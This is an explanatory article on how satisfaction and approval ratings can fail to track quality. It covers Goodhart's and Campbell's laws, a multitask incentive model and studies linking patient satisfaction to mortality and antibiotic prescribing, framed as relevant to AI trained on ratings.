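# When satisfaction and approval ratings stop tracking quality: evidence from medicine, education and customer service, and what it implies for AI trained on ratings

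## What approval ratings measure, and three ways they can fail

Hospitals, universities and companies ask people to rate their service, and many use the answers to set pay, decide promotions or rank providers. An approval metric is a number calculated from these answers, such as a satisfaction score or an average star rating. Managers rely on approval metrics because the results they care about tend to be slow, expensive or difficult to observe. People go to hospital to get better, and take a course to learn something they can still use a year later. Quality outcomes are results like these that an observer can record without asking anyone for approval. They include survival, correct treatment, later learning and repeat purchases.

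An approval metric is usually a proxy, something people measure in place of what matters. Its validity is how closely it follows the quality outcome when nobody is trying to raise the metric. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that validity comes in degrees "between total worthlessness and utter perfection" in a 1970s paper on judging social programmes (republished as Campbell, 2011). He approved of researchers using measures they knew to be partly biased, provided they used them critically.

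Ratings do sometimes diverge from quality, and complaints about this tend to conflate three claims: that the rating was a poor measure from the start, that rewarding high ratings made the service worse, and that somebody rigged the score. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. People make the same three claims about AI systems trained on or ranked by user ratings.

### Satisfaction and reported experience

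The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency, distinguishes patient satisfaction from patient experience. According to its *What Is Patient Experience?*, satisfaction concerns patients' expectations and whether care met them, while experience concerns whether something happened, or how often. "How happy were you with your doctor?" measures satisfaction, while "How often did your doctor listen to you?" measures experience. Two patients who got identical care can therefore differ in satisfaction just because one of them expected more. Fry's training presentation, *What Is Patient Experience and How Does CAHPS Measure It?*, pairs experience with frequency scales and "objective assessment", and satisfaction with rating scales and feelings. Experience ratings are not fully objective, though, since patients still answer from memory and most of the questions leave room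 for judgement.

This distinction explains the creation of CAHPS (Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems), a family of standard US surveys of patients' experience that AHRQ launched in 1995. The satisfaction surveys of the time varied from sponsor to sponsor and, according to AHRQ's *The CAHPS Program*, gave no usable information about what had happened during care. The designers also limited the questions to what patients are best placed to judge, such as communication and ease of access, as AHRQ's *About the CAHPS Program and Surveys* explains. The surveys aren't designed to establish whether the surgeon chose the right operation, and AHRQ recommends reading them alongside measures of effectiveness and safety.

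HCAHPS is the version for hospital stays. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal insurance programme Medicare, has published hospitals' results since 2008. A random sample of adult inpatients receives the 32-item survey between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge, according to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024). The results make up a quarter of the score that Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (HVBP), a Medicare programme, uses to adjust part of hospitals' payment.

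The questionnaire, CMS's *Hospital Experience Survey* (2024), mixes questions about what happened with questions about satisfaction. In most items, patients report how often something happened, such as whether doctors listened carefully to them never, sometimes, usually or always. The word "carefully" makes even that answer partly a matter of opinion. A yes-or-no item on whether the patient got written information about symptoms to look out for is closer to a plain report of fact. But patients also rate the hospital from 0 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible) and say whether they would recommend it to friends and family. Both are overall judgments, like those in older satisfaction surveys. "The HCAHPS score" can refer to either kind of item, so it is worth checking which ones a study used.

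A rating may also be valid for one kind of comparison but not for another. CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026) warns that the scores are meant for comparing hospitals, and that comparisons between wards or individual staff are unreliable without large samples. The survey questions don't name a particular doctor or nurse. A manager who ranks physicians by HCAHPS scores is therefore using them for a purpose nobody has validated.

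Surveys in other fields rely more on respondents' judgments. Universities use the student evaluation of teaching (SET), a questionnaire in which students rate a course or its teacher, usually at the end of term. Car makers judge their dealers, and often pay them, by a survey score called the Customer Satisfaction Index (CSI). Many companies use the Net Promoter Score (NPS), which is based on a single question about how likely the customer is to recommend the company, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the percentage answering 9 or 10 (the "promoters") minus the percentage answering 0 to 6 (the "detractors"). This calculation discards much of the information in the answers. A firm with 50% promoters and no detractors scores 50, as does a firm with 75% promoters and 25% detractors.

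*Measuring Your Net Promoter Score*, by the consultancy Bain, describes the Net Promoter Score (NPS) as a clear measure of performance through customers' eyes. Bain has also argued that ordinary satisfaction scores don't correlate consistently with what customers go on to do, which would make their validity weak. Bain has an interest in this claim because it promotes NPS, a rival metric.

A star rating is the average of the one-to-five-star scores that users leave on a website, and usually only some users choose to leave one. CMS calculates its "HCAHPS Star Ratings" differently, using the random-sample survey, and only for hospitals with at least 100 completed questionnaires.

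### The three failures and the evidence for each

Weak validity from the start means that the metric never followed the quality outcome closely, even before anyone had a reason to raise it. Researchers can test for this by correlating ratings with a quality outcome in a setting where little depends on the ratings. The usual problem is confounding, where a third factor affects both the rating and the outcome, creating a link between them or hiding one. For example, patients with minor complaints might recover quickly and give high ratings whatever their doctors did. CMS adjusts HCAHPS scores for patient characteristics that hospitals cannot control, and for whether people answered by post, phone or web. This helps, but it can only account for factors that were recorded.

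Degradation under reward is a fall in quality, or in the metric's validity, caused by rewarding the metric. Establishing it requires measuring quality before and after a change in the reward, preferably with a comparison group whose reward stayed the same, because quality changes for many other reasons. A correlation from a single year is not enough. The ratings can't serve as the measure of quality, because they may well rise while quality falls.

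Score manipulation means raising the metric by changing who answers or how they answer, without changing the service. To show it, an investigator has to compare the list of people served with the list of people who got a questionnaire, look at who returned it, and find out whether staff coached them, watched them or gave them anything. Fred Reichheld, the inventor of NPS, raised this problem in a Chief Marketer interview, *Reichheld's New Metric*, asking how a company can keep front-line employees from "pleading for higher scores and bribing customers".

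An audit can also uncover measurement problems that involve no cheating. Bain's *Creating a Reliable Metric* describes a business-to-business company that flooded its clients with surveys, got few replies and volatile scores, and could not tell which individuals had filled in the forms. Nor does a rising score with flat quality outcomes prove manipulation, since staff may have become more courteous, which is a real change in the service even if it does not improve patients' health.

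Studies of these questions report their results using a few standard statistics. A correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, but not how steep the line is. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 20% of one group and 10% of another get a prescription, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11 and the odds ratio is 2.25, slightly more than the ratio of the probabilities, which is 2. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which an event such as death occurs at any given moment among the people in each group who haven't yet experienced it, so 1.5 means the rate is 50% higher. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If the interval for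 a ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between the groups.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two sayings from the 1970s dominate discussion of what happens to a measure under pressure, and people often treat them as one. One comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. Central banks had found statistical relationships that seemed to let them steer the economy by controlling the money supply, but these relationships then broke down. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships anyway. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the quantities the authorities had chosen as targets.

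Goodhart made the remark as a humorous, throwaway line at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes", and he still used that wording in Goodhart (2006). The familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, is a later paraphrase. Goodhart's own sentence is about a statistical relationship and doesn't imply that the underlying service gets better or worse.

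Campbell stated two laws that correspond fairly well to score manipulation and degradation. He held that the more a quantitative social indicator is used in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example of police clearance rates (the share of crimes solved) shows both. Some officers improved the rate by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which changed the number but not the policing. Others let burglars off lightly if they confessed to a string of old burglaries, possibly including some they had not committed, which made the justice itself worse.

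Campbell also expected that once opinion surveys decided the fate of local services, there would be campaigns to get people to answer in a particular way, and something like the stuffing of ballot boxes. He acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. His examples illustrate his law well, but they don't show how often the harm occurs or how large it is.

### Why a reward moves effort

An economic model supplies the mechanism that the two laws leave out. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) observe that most jobs contain several tasks and that the employer can measure only some of them. In such jobs, pay both makes people work harder and directs their attention from one task to another.

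Suppose a building contractor spends *u* hours on things the client cannot measure, such as attention to detail or helpful advice, and *m* hours on something the client can measure, such as finishing on time. The contractor's pay is a fixed sum plus *a* times the measured result. The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The contractor finds an hour of either task equally burdensome, so the burden depends only on the total *u* + *m*, and the job is worthless to the client if *u* is zero.

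If the contractor moves one hour from *u* to *m*, the total is unchanged, so the contractor is no more tired, but the pay goes up by *a* times whatever the hour adds to the measured result. If *a* is even slightly above zero, each hour moved raises the pay, so the contractor keeps moving hours until *u* reaches zero and the client gets a job that is on time but worthless. If *a* is zero, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and will split the hours as the client asks (the model allows that people do some work without extra pay). The best contract is therefore a flat fee, even if the contractor does not mind risk and even though the client values punctuality.

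The result is stark because the assumptions are. In the more general version the two tasks need not compete so directly. Leave aside measurement noise, and write *B*ₘ for the value of one more unit of the measured work, *B*ᵤ for the value of one more unit of the unmeasured work, and *k* for the units of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work drives out. The best reward is then

*a* = *B*ₘ − *k* × *B*ᵤ

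When *k* is large, the reward should be small, and it can even be negative. But if doing one task makes the other easier, *k* is negative, and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly than its own value would suggest. Much of the dispute over paying for approval is about whether *k* is positive or negative. A doctor who gets good ratings for listening well may also diagnose better, or the time spent being agreeable may leave less time for the examination.

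The same framework covers manipulation, which is effort that raises the measure but produces nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

### A ten-hour example

Real work usually earns some approval, but pleasing the customer can earn more. Suppose a worker divides ten hours between the two. An hour of real work yields 1 unit of quality and 1 rating point. An hour of pleasing (small talk, flattery, agreeing with whatever the customer believes) yields no quality and 2 rating points. With *h* hours of real work, quality is *h* and the rating is *h* + 2 × (10 − *h*), or 20 − *h*. Each hour moved from pleasing to real work therefore raises quality by one unit and lowers the rating by one point.

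At first nobody pays for ratings, and the worker spends 8 hours on real work and 2 on pleasing. Quality is 8 and the rating is 12. Then the employer starts to pay for rating points, and the split becomes 2 and 8. Quality drops to 2 and the rating climbs to 18. (A worker who cared about nothing but the points would go all the way, to a quality of 0 and a rating of 20. The two remaining hours stand for conscience, or habit.)

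This worker now joins a team whose members differ only in skill. Skill multiplies everything a person does, so someone with a skill of 1.2 produces 20% more quality and 20% more approval in every hour than someone with a skill of 1. They all divide their hours the same way, 8 and 2 before the change and 2 and 8 after it.

| Skill | Quality before | Rating before | Quality after | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
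| 0.8 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| 1.2 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 2.4 | 21.6 |

Before the change, every worker's rating is exactly 1.5 times their quality, and afterwards it is exactly 9 times their quality. The correlation between rating and quality is therefore +1 in both periods, and an analyst who used it to check the metric's validity in the second period would conclude that the metric was valid. Yet the best worker now delivers less than the worst one did before, and a rating of 14.4, which used to go with a quality of 9.6, now goes with 1.6. The employer can still use the ratings to identify the most skilled person on the team, but they are now useless for judging how much good the team does.

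The same arithmetic can produce other correlations. If the workers had equal skill and differed only in how they split their hours, the correlation would be −1, even with no reward involved. If the analyst pooled the six pairs of numbers in the table, it would be about −0.59. The correlation between ratings and quality depends heavily on why the people in the sample differ, which is one reason studies of the same metric can disagree without any of them being wrong.

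So the correlation between ratings and quality is not enough to establish whether degradation has occurred. In the example, the average rating rises by half while quality falls by three quarters, and the employer can discover this only by measuring quality before and after the change in pay.

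## Do satisfied patients die sooner? An association and its rival explanations

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) reported that the Americans most satisfied with their health care died at a higher rate over the next few years than the least satisfied. The association is in the data, but it is much more doubtful that satisfaction, or anything doctors do to earn it, causes the deaths, although critics of patient surveys took the finding as evidence that pleasing patients can kill them. Studies that compare hospitals find the opposite association.

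### The 2012 study

The data came from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), which interviews a nationally representative sample of Americans several times over two years. Fenton and colleagues compared satisfaction in the first year with health care use in the second for 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor at least once in the previous year. For the 36,428 who joined between 2000 and 2005, they also checked death records up to the end of 2006. Of these people, 1,396 (3.8%) died over an average follow-up of 3.9 years.

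The satisfaction score combined five CAHPS questions. Four asked how often in the past 12 months doctors and other providers had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with the patient. The fifth asked for a rating of all their health care from 0 to 10. AHRQ classifies the first four as measures of experience, but Fenton and colleagues call the whole score satisfaction. Respondents rated all their providers together, so no individual doctor would have benefited from a good rating. The study is therefore evidence about whether ratings are valid, but it can't show whether they become less valid when they are rewarded.

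Fenton and colleagues divided the sample into quartiles, four groups of roughly equal size, from least to most satisfied. They adjusted for factors including age, sex, race, income, education, insurance, smoking, chronic diseases, self-rated health and use of care in the previous year. The most satisfied quartile compares with the least satisfied as follows.

| Outcome | Most satisfied against least satisfied | 95% confidence interval |
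|---|---|---|
| Any emergency department visit | odds ratio 0.92 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| Any hospital admission | odds ratio 1.12 | 1.02 to 1.23 |
| Total spending | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% |
| Death | hazard ratio 1.26 | 1.05 to 1.53 |

Since 3.8% of the sample died, a 26% higher death rate means very roughly one extra death per 100 people over four years. But the risk did not rise steadily with satisfaction. The hazard ratios for the second and third quartiles were 1.08 and 1.02, both compatible with no difference, so the association comes entirely from the most satisfied quartile. The evidence for a spending gap is also weaker than it looks, because before adjustment the most satisfied patients cost only about 2% more than the least satisfied.

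Severe illness could explain the association, because very ill people depend on their doctors and feel grateful to them, and are also more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the sickest respondents, those with poor self-rated health or at least three chronic diseases. (They write "and", but they removed 16% of the sample and only about 4% rated their health as poor, so they must have excluded people with either.) The hazard ratio rose to 1.44 (interval 1.10 to 1.88).

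### The discretionary-care explanation

Fenton and colleagues suggested that the most satisfied patients may be getting more discretionary care, meaning tests and treatments with little or no medical benefit, and that some of it harms them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Patients often ask for discretionary care. The study did not measure requests, and the authors relied on earlier research here.
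2. Doctors often agree, and patients who get what they asked for are more satisfied. This also came from earlier research, some of it on antibiotics.
3. The most satisfied patients therefore receive more discretionary care. The study measured this only in part. Admissions and spending were higher, but nobody assessed whether the patients needed the care.
4. The extra care kills some people who would otherwise have lived. The study did not measure this.

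To support the third premise, the authors pointed out that the most satisfied patients had more hospital admissions but fewer emergency visits. Urgent admissions usually begin in the emergency department, so the extra admissions may have been less urgent. For the fourth, they cited comparisons of US regions, which found that Medicare patients in regions with more intensive care had higher mortality and no better quality of care. Both findings are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but neither establishes that the patients who received unnecessary care were the ones who died.

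The authors acknowledged that some people may tend both to be satisfied and to receive discretionary care. They doubted that satisfaction was just a marker of illness, because the more satisfied patients reported better health and the association grew stronger when the sickest patients were left out.

### Deaths that medical care could not have prevented

Xu, Buta and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*. One of them, Hays (2015), presented the detailed results in a talk, *Can patients be satisfied to death?*. The researchers separated "amenable" deaths, which good medical care can prevent, from other deaths, such as Hays's example of a death from end-stage pancreatic cancer. The reasoning was that if satisfied patients die because of the care they get, the association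 should appear mainly in the amenable deaths.

The hazard ratio for the top quartile was nearly the same for non-amenable deaths (1.26) and amenable deaths (1.23), but only the association with non-amenable deaths was statistically significant. The difference in significance arose because only 21% of the 1,287 deaths analysed, or about 270, were amenable, too few to detect an effect of that size reliably. The non-significant result therefore doesn't show that satisfaction is unrelated to preventable deaths.

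The result for non-amenable deaths is more informative. The most satisfied patients died more often even of conditions that medicine could do little about, which suggests that they differed from other patients in some way unrelated to treatment. The test isn't perfect, since an unnecessary operation can hasten the death of someone with an incurable disease.

Xu and colleagues also found that more than half of respondents had moved to a different satisfaction quartile a year later, and that more than half of the deaths happened over two years after the rating. A single rating is therefore a poor record of someone's experience over the following years. People in the top quartile in both years had a hazard ratio of only 1.09 compared with people in the bottom quartile in both years, a difference chance could easily produce. If satisfaction exposed people to harmful care, two years of it should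 have been worse than one, although this comparison is less certain because it involves fewer people.

Of the five survey questions analyzed separately, only the one on time predicted death. Patients who said their doctors always spent enough time with them had a hazard ratio of 1.17, while the ratio for careful listening was 0.98. Doctors may well spend longer with seriously ill patients. The result could also be a fluke, because five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive.

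Both sides had a position to defend. Hays (2016) lists the reanalysis among the "CAHPS Team" responses to misinformation about patient surveys. He interprets the data as reflecting the intensive care that Americans receive near the end of life, which would mean that approaching death improves the ratings. Elliott, Haviland and colleagues (2013) offer some support for this. Among 402,593 Medicare enrollees, the 12,102 who died within a year of the survey had reported slightly better experiences of getting care quickly, a difference of about 2%.

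### What adjusting for self-rated health might do

Three of the four people who wrote the 2012 paper returned to the question with a larger sample. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) used the same five questions and covered 92,952 MEPS respondents from 2000 to 2015. It counted only deaths during the two years of the survey, reported by a household member or another proxy, such as a neighbour. One aim was a more precise estimate, but precision depends mostly on the number of deaths, and the shorter follow-up yielded 907, fewer than in the 2012 paper.

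They ran the analysis three times, adjusting for more variables each time. The table gives the odds ratios for death relative to the least satisfied quartile.

| Satisfaction quartile | Adjusted for age, sex, income and similar factors | Self-reported health added | Smoking, chronic conditions and use of care added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.97 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| Third | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
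| Top | 0.91 (0.73 to 1.14) | 1.57 (1.25 to 1.98) | 1.59 (1.26 to 2.02) |

(In the abstract the authors call the middle set of figures hazard ratios, but in the results table they give them as odds ratios, which is what their method, logistic regression, produces. Since only 1% of respondents died, the two would be nearly equal.)

The first analysis showed no association. One appeared only when the researchers adjusted for how healthy people said they were. Jerant and colleagues regard this as an answer to the critics who had blamed the 2012 result on too little adjustment for illness. They argue that adjusting for more illness should have weakened the association, but it strengthened it. This is a fair reply to the simplest version of the criticism, but the result now depends on one adjustment, so it matters what that adjustment does.

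Healthy people tend to be more satisfied and are less likely to die, which could hide a real harm that satisfied patients suffer from their care. Comparing equally healthy people would then reveal that harm.

But the researchers compared people who gave similar answers about their health, on a scale from "excellent" to "poor" and in a 12-item questionnaire, and such people are not necessarily equally healthy. This allows for another hypothesis, which none of these studies tests directly. Some people rate both their doctors and their own health generously. When a generous rater and a strict rater both call their health "good", the generous one is probably in worse health. So among people with the same self-rating, the satisfied ones would tend to be sicker, and more of them would die, even if their doctors treated everyone identically.

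Here is an invented example with four groups of 1,000 people. Strict raters give their doctors low marks and generous raters give high marks, regardless of the care they receive.

| True health | Type of rater | Satisfaction | Self-rated health | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | Strict | Low | Good | 10 |
| Well | Generous | High | Excellent | 10 |
| Ill | Strict | Low | Poor | 30 |
| Ill | Generous | High | Good | 30 |

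Overall, 40 of the 2,000 satisfied people die, and so do 40 of the 2,000 dissatisfied people, so satisfaction has no connection with death. An analyst then adjusts for self-rated health by comparing only people who gave the same answer. The only answer that both satisfied and dissatisfied people gave is "good", and among those who gave it, 30 satisfied people die for every 10 dissatisfied ones. The adjustment created this threefold difference. Statisticians call this collider bias. Self-rated health depends on both true health and generosity, so the two become correlated among people who gave the same answer.

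People who feel healthier tend to be more satisfied with their care. In Jerant and colleagues' data, people who called their health "good" had 38% lower odds of being in the top quartile for satisfaction than people who called it "excellent", after adjustment for diagnoses and use of care. *Patients Satisfied with Care Report Better Quality of Life and Self-Rated Health*, a study of hospital inpatients, also found that more satisfied patients rated their own health higher, independent of their underlying conditions. Feeling healthy may make people more satisfied, but good care may also make people feel better, which would produce the same pattern.

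There is also evidence against the hypothesis. If generous raters were hiding their illnesses, adding chronic conditions, prescriptions and hospital stays to the analysis should have exposed some of those illnesses and weakened the association. Instead, the odds ratio went from 1.57 to 1.59. The strength of this evidence depends on how well those variables capture true health, and the count of chronic conditions did poorly, since it hardly predicted death once the other variables were in the model. A better test would adjust for diagnoses and use of care but not for the self-ratings, which none of the three analyses does.

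Self-rated health also reflects more than style. People who rated their health as poor had about four times the odds of dying as those who rated it excellent. Cao, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Rated Health as an Independent Predictor of All-Cause Mortality* that self-rated health predicts death among heart-attack patients in the Chinese city of Tianjin. The hypothesis requires only that style makes up part of the rating.

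Gupta, Patel and Lis had earlier reported that more satisfied cancer patients survived longer. In *Self-rated health supersedes patient satisfaction with service quality* (2015), a study of 917 men with prostate cancer, they concluded that self-rated health took over from satisfaction as the predictor of survival. Adjusting for self-rated health therefore removed an apparent benefit of satisfaction in one setting and produced an apparent harm in the other. Real differences in health and generous rating would both shift the estimates this way, so the comparison can't distinguish between them, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on self-rated health.

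Two other features of the 2019 results make it harder to read the association as causal. The first is the size of the effect. Current smokers had 1.79 times non-smokers' odds of dying in the same analysis, so being highly satisfied would have to be nearly as dangerous as smoking over a two-year period. The second is that the association appeared only in women. Women normally had about half men's odds of dying, but this advantage vanished in the top satisfaction quartile. Jerant and colleagues speculate that women may be more exposed to low-value care because they use more care overall, but they had not predicted the difference, and it was the only significant one among several they tested. Satisfaction scores became more important over the study period, but they found no evidence that the association differed between 2000–2005 and 2006–2015.

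### Hospitals with better ratings

Studies that compare hospitals instead of individual patients mostly find that better ratings go with better outcomes. *Relationship Between Patient Satisfaction With Inpatient Care and Hospital Readmission* (Boulding and colleagues, 2011) looked at patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia between 2005 and 2008. Hospitals with more satisfied patients had fewer readmissions within 30 days, even after adjustment for the hospitals' clinical performance. Readmission is a weaker outcome than death for this purpose, though. *Does Patient Experience Predict 30-Day Readmission?* (2018) also points out that patients may fill in the survey after being readmitted. Readmission could sour their view of the first stay, so the causation could run backwards.

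Mortality shows the same pattern. The Center for Health Journalism, in *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?*, describes a study by Harvard researchers in which hospitals with higher HCAHPS scores had lower mortality and fewer readmissions. A literature review by Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, concludes that better patient experiences are associated with better clinical outcomes and safer hospitals. Several of its authors also worked on the reanalysis of Fenton's data.

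Simple comparisons of hospitals can mislead because patients are not spread among them at random. Healthier or richer people may end up in the hospitals with the best ratings. Doyle, Graves and Gruber (2019), in *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*, addressed this problem by comparing patients picked up by different ambulance companies. Many American towns have several such companies, and which one answers a call depends on whose turn it is or who is free. The companies tend to take patients to different hospitals, so two neighbours with the same emergency can go to different hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health.

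For each patient, the researchers averaged the patient-experience scores of the hospitals where the patient's ambulance company took its other patients. They used this average to predict the score of the hospital where the patient ended up, then related the predicted score to the patient's survival, comparing only people from the same postal code. The patients were on Medicare and had one of 29 conditions, such as stroke or a broken hip, for which people can't easily put off going to hospital. The study covered 546,700 such episodes, 451,503 of which had a full year of follow-up.

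Going to a hospital that scored 10 points higher on patient experience reduced the chance of dying within a year by 2.8 percentage points, from an average of 37.2%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 5 points. It also reduced the chance of readmission within 30 days by 2.1 points, from an average of 15%. The estimate for deaths within 30 days was also favourable, but too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero.

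The design appears to have worked reasonably well. Patients whose ambulances tended to go to high-scoring hospitals were similar to the others in age and previous illness, although slightly fewer had dementia, and adjusting for their illnesses barely changed the result. A simple comparison of hospitals without the ambulance method gave a reduction in one-year deaths of only 0.6 points, so the uneven distribution of patients seems to have been hiding the advantage of the better-rated hospitals. When Doyle and colleagues included the hospitals' clinical processes, mortality rates and readmission rates in the same analysis, the estimate for patient experience fell to 2.1 points and just missed statistical significance. This makes it less clear that the ratings add information beyond these other measures.

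### Why patients and hospitals can give opposite answers

These results are compatible with the individual-level ones because the question is different. Fenton and Jerant compared people who differed in temperament, expectations and health as well as in their care. Most of the primary care studies that Jerant and colleagues cite found that patients' characteristics affect satisfaction scores more than doctors' do. Averaging over many patients evens out much of this variation.

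Suppose a rating is the sum of a hospital part and a personal part. The hospital part varies between hospitals with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1 point, and the personal part varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the hospital accounts for only 1 part in 101 of the variance in individual ratings, or about 1%. If each hospital's score is the average of 400 patients, the standard deviation of the personal part falls to 10 ÷ √400, or 0.5, and its variance to 0.25. The hospital now accounts for 1 part in 1.25, which is 80%. The same questionnaire that told us mostly about the patient now tells us mostly about the hospital. (This assumes that generous raters don't cluster in particular hospitals, a problem that CMS's adjustment for patient characteristics can only partly solve.)

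The ambulance study also avoids the generous-rater problem, if that problem exists. The hospitals' scores came from earlier patients, so whether someone was a generous rater could not affect both the score and that person's own survival.

The studies also cover different kinds of care. The MEPS questions covered a whole year of care, from routine check-ups to surgery. Patients have plenty of chances in a year to ask for things they don't need, but someone who arrives by ambulance with a stroke has few. The ambulance study therefore can't rule out that doctors sometimes harm patients by giving them what they want, for instance by prescribing opioids too readily.

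It also does not imply that a hospital would save lives by raising its score. Doyle and colleagues in effect randomised which hospital a patient went to, not how hard the hospital tried to please people. Large hospitals and teaching hospitals tend to do better on the quality measures in their study, and a well-run hospital may have both attentive nurses and competent surgeons. Its rating would then be a good guide for choosing where to be treated, but a manager who raised the rating without running the hospital better might not improve survival.

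## Giving patients what they ask for: antibiotics and ratings

People with a heavy cold often go to the doctor hoping for an antibiotic. Giving patients what they ask for or hope for is called request fulfilment. Patients know at once whether they got a prescription but usually can't tell whether it helped, so they may give high ratings to a service that has no benefit.

Jerant, who worked on both mortality papers, also led a study of 1,319 medical visits, summarised in I.M. Matters (2017). Patients made at least one request at 68% of the visits, and clinicians fulfilled 85% of the 1,691 requests. According to The Hospitalist, satisfaction was about 20 percentile points lower when the clinician refused a referral or a new medicine, 11 points lower when they refused pain medication and 9 points lower when they refused a laboratory test. The study also looked at requests for antibiotics, but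 The Hospitalist doesn't list them among the refusals that lowered satisfaction.

### Why colds make a good test

Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so doctors shouldn't prescribe them for viral infections. This gives researchers a standard that the mortality studies lacked, because they can check from the records whether a doctor made the right decision.

Patients also have difficulty noticing the mistake, because they recover either way. Coenen, Francis and colleagues (2013), in *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, followed adults with an acute cough in 13 European countries. Symptoms typically took 12 days to clear, and a week after the visit they were about as bad in patients who had received antibiotics as in similar patients who hadn't. A patient who takes antibiotics and then recovers may well conclude that they worked.

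The harm from antibiotics comes later or falls on other people. Kathleen Li, an emergency physician quoted in Michigan Medicine's *Hospital-affiliated doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics through telehealth than third-party physicians*, mentions stomach trouble and allergic reactions for the patient, and antibiotic resistance for everyone. A rating left just after the appointment can't reflect either kind of harm.

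Most of these studies use the broader category of respiratory tract infections, which makes the test less clear-cut. That category includes sinusitis and sore throats, and bacteria cause some of those.

### Ratings on a telemedicine service

*Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018) analysed 8,437 appointments with 85 doctors on a US telemedicine service between 2013 and 2016. Patients rated their doctor from zero to five stars. The doctors prescribed antibiotics at 66% of the appointments. A paediatrician commenting on the study in KETR's *Patients Give Doctors High Marks For Prescribing Antibiotics For Common Sniffles* said this was about twice what the prevalence of bacterial infections would justify.

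Of the patients who got an antibiotic, 90.9% gave five stars, compared with 86.0% of those who got another drug and 72.5% of those who got no prescription. In the study's statistical model, patients who got an antibiotic had 3.23 times the odds of giving five stars as those who got no prescription (interval 2.67 to 3.91), and patients who got another drug had 2.21 times the odds.

Most of the difference is between patients who got a drug and patients who got none. Approval was 13.5 percentage points higher among patients given a drug other than an antibiotic than among those given nothing, and another 4.9 points higher among those given an antibiotic, for a total difference of 18.4 points. Some of the approval for the other drugs may be deserved, since a cough medicine or nasal spray can relieve symptoms without curing the illness.

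The doctors' antibiotic prescribing rates ranged from 19% to 90% of appointments. The correlation between a doctor's prescribing rate and satisfaction rating was 0.41, so prescribing could account for about 17% of the variance in ratings (0.41 squared). Low prescribers rarely ranked near the top. *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018), an NEJM blog post by the infectious-disease doctor Paul Sax, quotes the paper's finding that a doctor had to prescribe antibiotics at least half the time to reach the top quarter for satisfaction. Almost all the doctors above the 90th percentile prescribed them more than 75% of the time.

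Confounding could explain part of this. I.M. Matters' *Shorter telemedicine visits for respiratory tract infections associated with antibiotic prescribing* (2018) describes a larger sample from the same period, in which 49% of visits were for sinusitis. Doctors prescribed antibiotics at 91% of the sinusitis visits but at only 15% of visits for some other infections. Patients who got an antibiotic therefore often had a different illness from those who didn't, and may have been pleased to get a definite diagnosis.

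### Small differences in score, large differences in rank

The same association appears among general practices in England, where patients rate their practice in a national survey. *Antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction in primary care* (Ashworth, White and colleagues) compared the 2012 survey results of 7,800 practices with the volume of antibiotics each prescribed. Of 13 prescribing measures, antibiotic volume was the strongest predictor of overall satisfaction. A practice that prescribed 25% less than an otherwise similar one would score 0.5 to 1.0% lower on satisfaction, placing it 3 to 6 percentiles lower in the national ranking.

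These figures come from comparing practices at one time, so we can't infer from them what would happen if a practice cut its prescribing. We also can't tell whether the dissatisfied patients were the ones who had gone without antibiotics, because the survey went to a sample of all registered adults.

Asking patients about specific experiences instead of overall satisfaction doesn't necessarily stop the prescription from affecting their answers. Healio's *Antibiotic prescribing influences patient satisfaction* (2015) reports that the association between antibiotic prescribing and ratings was weakest for patients' overall experience of the practice and about twice as strong for whether the doctor treated them with care and concern. A patient who wanted an antibiotic and didn't get one may conclude that the doctor didn't care.

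A 1% difference in score can matter a lot in a ranking, though it hardly matters if an employer looks at the score itself. When most scores are close together, a small increase moves someone ahead of many competitors. Martinez told Advisory Board (2018) that physicians are usually judged by their percentile. Patients on the telemedicine service she studied also distinguished between doctors with 4.7 and 4.9 stars, according to KETR.

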